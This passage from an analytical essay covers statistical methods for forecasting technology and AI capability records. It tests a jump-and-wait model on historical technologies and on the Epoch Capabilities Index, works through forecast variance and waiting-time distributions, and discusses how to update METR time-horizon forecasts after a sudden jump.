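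SAW forecasts a path by adding the expected wait to the date of the last step, then adding the expected step, and repeating. The basic formula doesn't account for how long the current wait has lasted, so the predicted date can be in the past. When it is, a forecaster needs the correction for unfinished intervals.

### How well it predicted 25 technologies

Sood and colleagues tested SAW on 25 technologies in lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. They held back the last five years of data for each technology, up to 2009, and forecast those years from the earlier data. The table shows the median error across the technologies, in natural logarithms.

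| Method | Without explanatory variables | With them |
|---|---|---|
| SAW | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | – |
| Logistic curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Exponential curve | 0.45 | 0.30 |

An error of 0.20 means the forecast was off by a factor of about 1.22, compared with 1.27 for predicting no change and 1.57 for the exponential. SAW with explanatory variables was off by a factor of 1.14, but adding the variables raised its median percentage error from 5% to 7%, which only tied with several other models.

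The no-change forecast did well because many of these technologies rarely improved. SAW's average predicted wait was longer than the five-year test for 11 of the 25 technologies, and almost 20 years for incandescent lamps. The no-change forecast's errors rounded to zero for five technologies, including flow batteries and copper cables. It did much worse on some technologies that improved quickly, and its errors for LEDs and laser printers averaged 1.39, or a factor of four.

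Another problem is that SAW's predictions for fibre optics imply much faster growth than an exponential curve fitted to the same technology. SAW predicted an average step of 2.19 and an average wait of 1.88 years, which implies growth of 1.16 a year, while the exponential gives 0.44. Over five years, SAW's rate means 330-fold growth, compared with ninefold for the exponential. Dividing the mean step by the mean wait gives the right long-run rate under the renewal-reward theorem, but SAW's averages are predictions that also reflect other technologies and the explanatory variables, so they needn't match fibre's past growth. In the test years, SAW's error for fibre was 1.21, compared with 0.77 for the exponential.

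The data are also yearly, so they can't show two steps in one year or a wait of seven weeks. Measured yearly, an AI record would appear to rise every year with no waits. SAW's structure is useful for AI, but its estimates from lamps and printers aren't.

### The spread of a forecast

A forecast of total growth over T days has two sources of uncertainty, the number of jumps and their sizes. Let m_J and m_W be the average jump and wait, s_J and s_W their standard deviations, ρ the correlation between a jump and the wait before it, and r the average rate, m_J / m_W. Over a long enough period:

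expected growth ≈ rT

variance of growth ≈ (T / m_W) × (s_J² + r²s_W² − 2ρ × r × s_J × s_W)

The second bracket is the variance of J − rW, where J − rW is the size of a jump minus the growth that the average rate would have produced during its wait. If longer waits tend to bring larger jumps, ρ is positive and the spread narrows, because the larger jump offsets the longer wait. If longer waits tend to bring smaller jumps, the spread widens. The formula assumes that each pair of jump and wait is independent of the others.

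If a new record is equally likely every day and the jump's size doesn't depend on when the record occurs, the variance becomes (T / m_W) × (m_J² + s_J²).

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, took a simpler approach to the costs of 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which changes by an average amount plus random noise in every equal time step. In the version with independent noise, the variance of a forecast τ steps ahead is:

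variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K² is the variance of the noise in one step, and m is the number of past steps used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from future noise and the second from error in the estimated drift. The second term dominates when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data go back.

This method needs no release dates, so it suits annual cost data. It suits a monthly capability record less well, because most monthly changes are zero and a random walk with normal noise can fall, while a record cannot. It also can't give the probability that a record will still stand on a certain date. Over long periods, though, the variance grows in the same way under both methods.

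### A test on the ECI

The next table lists Epoch AI's public ECI records since September 2024. Its scores come from a later fit of the index than some of the scores above, and differ from those by up to about a point. Each row gives only the best score of the day, so OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which both beat the old record on 16 April 2025, count as one jump.

| Record | Release | Score | Wait (days) | Jump (points) |
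|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 | – | – |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 | 96 | 6.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.63 | 104 | 1.96 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.06 | 16 | 2.43 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 147.51 | 55 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 58 | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.29 | 61 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.06 | 42 | 2.77 |
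| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | 23 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 | 56 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 | 28 | 2.33 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 | 49 | 3.16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | 47 | 0.77 |

Suppose a forecaster on 23 April 2026 wanted to predict the record on 3 September, 133 days later. The 11 jumps up to then averaged 2.28 points and the waits 53.5 days, which gives 15.6 points a year. The expected gain is 5.7 points:

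161.7 + 5.7 = 167.4

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September and scored 167.

The standard deviations are 1.55 points for the jumps and 27.5 days for the waits. The correlation between them affects the spread considerably.

| Correlation between wait and jump | Standard deviation of the 133-day forecast |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.7 points |
| 0 | 3.1 points |
| 0.27, as measured | 2.6 points |
| 0.5 | 2.2 points |

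The measured correlation depends on a single model, o1, which made the largest jump after the second-longest wait. Without o1, the correlation changes from 0.27 to −0.28, so it is too weak a basis for narrowing a forecast.

The rate is estimated from 11 waits covering 588 days, and uncertainty about it multiplies the variance by 1 + 133/588, the same correction as in Farmer and Lafond's formula. This raises the standard deviation from 2.6 to 2.9 points and gives an approximate 90% interval of 162 to 173.

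The central forecast should also be slightly lower for a date chosen in advance. A straight line from one record day to another passes through the tops of the steps, but an arbitrary date usually falls partway through a wait. Counting from the day of a record, the expected number of later jumps is roughly:

T / m_W + (s_W² / m_W² − 1) / 2

For 133 days, this gives 2.1 jumps instead of 2.5 and lowers the forecast by almost a point, to 166.5. The correction disappears if a record is equally likely every day.

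### Why one hit proves little

The forecast was close partly because the test date, 3 September, was a day on which the record jumped. On 31 August, Claude Fable 5 still held the record in Epoch AI's data, at 162.5. The same method gives about 167.2 for that date, which is almost five points too high.

Any rate between 6 and 23 points a year would also have worked, because it would have predicted a score within three points of 167, and the 90% intervals for recent record-holders extend about that far either way. The choice of starting record makes little difference over so short a period.

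| Rate measured from | Points a year | Forecast for 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 11.4 | 165.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 17.2 | 168.0 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 15.6 | 167.4 |
| o1, December 2024 | 14.1 | 166.9 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 16.5 | 167.7 |
| GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 21.1 | 169.4 |

In the earlier fit of the index, the rise from o1-preview's 135.9 to GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3 works out to 15.8 points a year, which gives a forecast of 167.0. Epoch AI's rate of 15 points a year since April 2024 gives 167.2. The forecasts in this table based on 11.4 and 21.1 points a year are only 3.5 points apart, but the gap would be almost 20 points after two years.

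Repeated forecasts, like those in Epoch AI's expanding-window test, are a better check. Starting from each record between o3 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and using only the earlier records in the table, gives nine forecasts for 133 days ahead. They miss the actual record by an average of 1.4 points, while predicting no change misses by 4.9. The worst forecast is 3.5 points too high.

The method seems useful for the ECI, where two or three jumps usually fit into 133 days. The no-change forecast that did well on lamps and batteries does badly here. But the nine periods overlap and amount to about four separate ones. The scores also come from a later fit, so they contain information that nobody had at the time.

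Predicting the size of a single jump is harder. One method is to multiply the average rate by the wait until the next release. Applied to each model from o3 to Claude Fable 5, this forecasts ten jumps, the last being the one to GPT-6 Astra. The average error is 1.28 points, even with the release dates known in advance. Ignoring the wait and predicting the average past jump each time gives an average error of 1.26 points. Both errors are large compared with the average jump of 2.0 points.

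### The latest record

Globaia puts the top of the ECI at 174 in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates Fable 5.2, one of the two leaders that Hong tested, to 9 November. If the new record was set that day, the April forecast for it would have been 170.2, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 177. Restarting the forecast from GPT-6 Astra gives almost the same central value, but the range ends at around 173.

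The record was therefore about four points higher than expected, which is unusual for the later forecast but not for the earlier one. Some of the gap may come from the index. Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122, about four points lower than the March 2023 version's score in the table above. Epoch AI may have refitted the index, or Globaia may have used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 121.9. Epoch AI also says it may revise the two scores that fix the scale. The safest check is to compare the predicted 2.8 points with the difference between GPT-6 Astra and the new record-holder in the same edition of the index.

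Progress may also have sped up, in which case a two-year average would underestimate the current rate. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic supports this, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 according to The Indian Express. The public records up to April are less clear, because the size of the speed-up depends on where they are split. Splitting them at GPT-5 Pro gives 12.8 points a year before and 21.1 after, but splitting them at GPT-5, two months earlier, gives 14.8 and 16.5.

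### Will there be a new record by a certain date?

Questions with a deadline often depend on whether anything happens before it. If the chance of a new record is the same every day, the chance of none within t days is e^(−t/m_W). The ECI waits have been more regular than that. A gamma distribution with a shape of 4 fits their mean and spread fairly well, and with x = 4t / m_W it gives:

chance of no new record = e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6)

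| Days after a record | No new record, constant chance | No new record, gamma with shape 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57% | 81% |
| 60 | 33% | 34% |
| 90 | 19% | 10% |
| 120 | 11% | 2% |

The two models also differ on whether a long wait makes a jump more likely. With a constant chance, the probability of a new record in the next 30 days is always 43%. With the gamma distribution, it is 19% on the day after a record, 58% after a month and 72% after two months.

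Some evidence supports the more regular pattern. The 16 waits from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Fable 5 average 52 days. If arrivals were random with that average, the median wait would be 36 days, compared with the seven weeks that The Decoder reported. There would also be a 90% chance of at least one wait longer than the actual maximum of 104 days. Regular product releases would explain the pattern.

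But a long wait can also mean progress has slowed. A forecaster who assumes a constant daily chance of a new record, but is unsure of its value, should lower the estimate as the wait goes on. After 11 records in 588 days, the estimate is one every 53 days. After another 60 days without a record, it falls to one every 59 days. Someone who believes in regular releases has to weigh that effect against the expectation that a record is due. In the older technologies, Sood and colleagues found no clear effect of the last step or the last wait on the length of the next wait.

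### When a jump arrives before the deadline

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. This is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, so it is shorter than the usual 50% horizon. The record was 1.5 hours, and the panel's median forecast was 3.4 hours, an increase of 1.18 doublings. On 8 May, METR posted a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That jump covered 1.05 of the 1.18 doublings, with almost eight months left in the forecast period.

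The forecast should start from the new level and add growth for the 237 days that remained. Only removing the part of the old forecast below 3.1 hours would ignore how early the jump came.

| Assumption after 8 May | Forecast for 31 December |
|---|---|
| Keep the old median | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every 10 months | 5.3 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months | 12 hours |

The first row makes sense only if the jump used up most of the progress that would otherwise have come later in the year. The second uses the pace the panel's median would imply over a full year. The third uses the trend in METR's original plot, as Newsroom America reports it. The jump doesn't show which pace is right, so a sensible update would raise the median well above 3.4 hours and widen the range.

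A single jump should change the estimated level much more than the estimated rate. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5 by about 4.5 ECI points, twice the average jump. A forecaster would start from 167 instead of 162.5, but the average rate since o1-mini would rise only from 14.9 to 15.4 points a year.

Part of the jump may be measurement error. If a forecaster had expected 1.9 hours in May and considered that estimate as uncertain as METR's measurement of 3.1 hours, the best guess for the model's true 80% horizon would be halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.4 hours. Doubling every four months would then give 9.4 hours by the end of the year, compared with 12 when starting from 3.1. But if the forecast is of METR's published figure, 3.1 hours remains the minimum unless METR revises it.

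Fithian found the difficulty curve nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so large horizon multipliers in that range shouldn't count as evidence that horizons of several hours will grow as fast.

METR changed its test before the question closed. It had estimated the early Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at at least 16 hours, about five times the model's 80% horizon. If that ratio held, an 80% horizon of 12 hours would mean a 50% horizon of around 60 hours, far outside the range the old tasks could measure. The latest value is now in the 20 November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Because the update uses much longer tasks, a forecaster should compare the new record with Mythos Preview's score on the same tasks and check which task suite counts for the question.

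As of 20 November, 41 days remain. Smooth doubling every four months would add about 26% in that time, but the published record will either stay the same or jump. METR needs time for testing, so a model released after mid-December may be too late to count.
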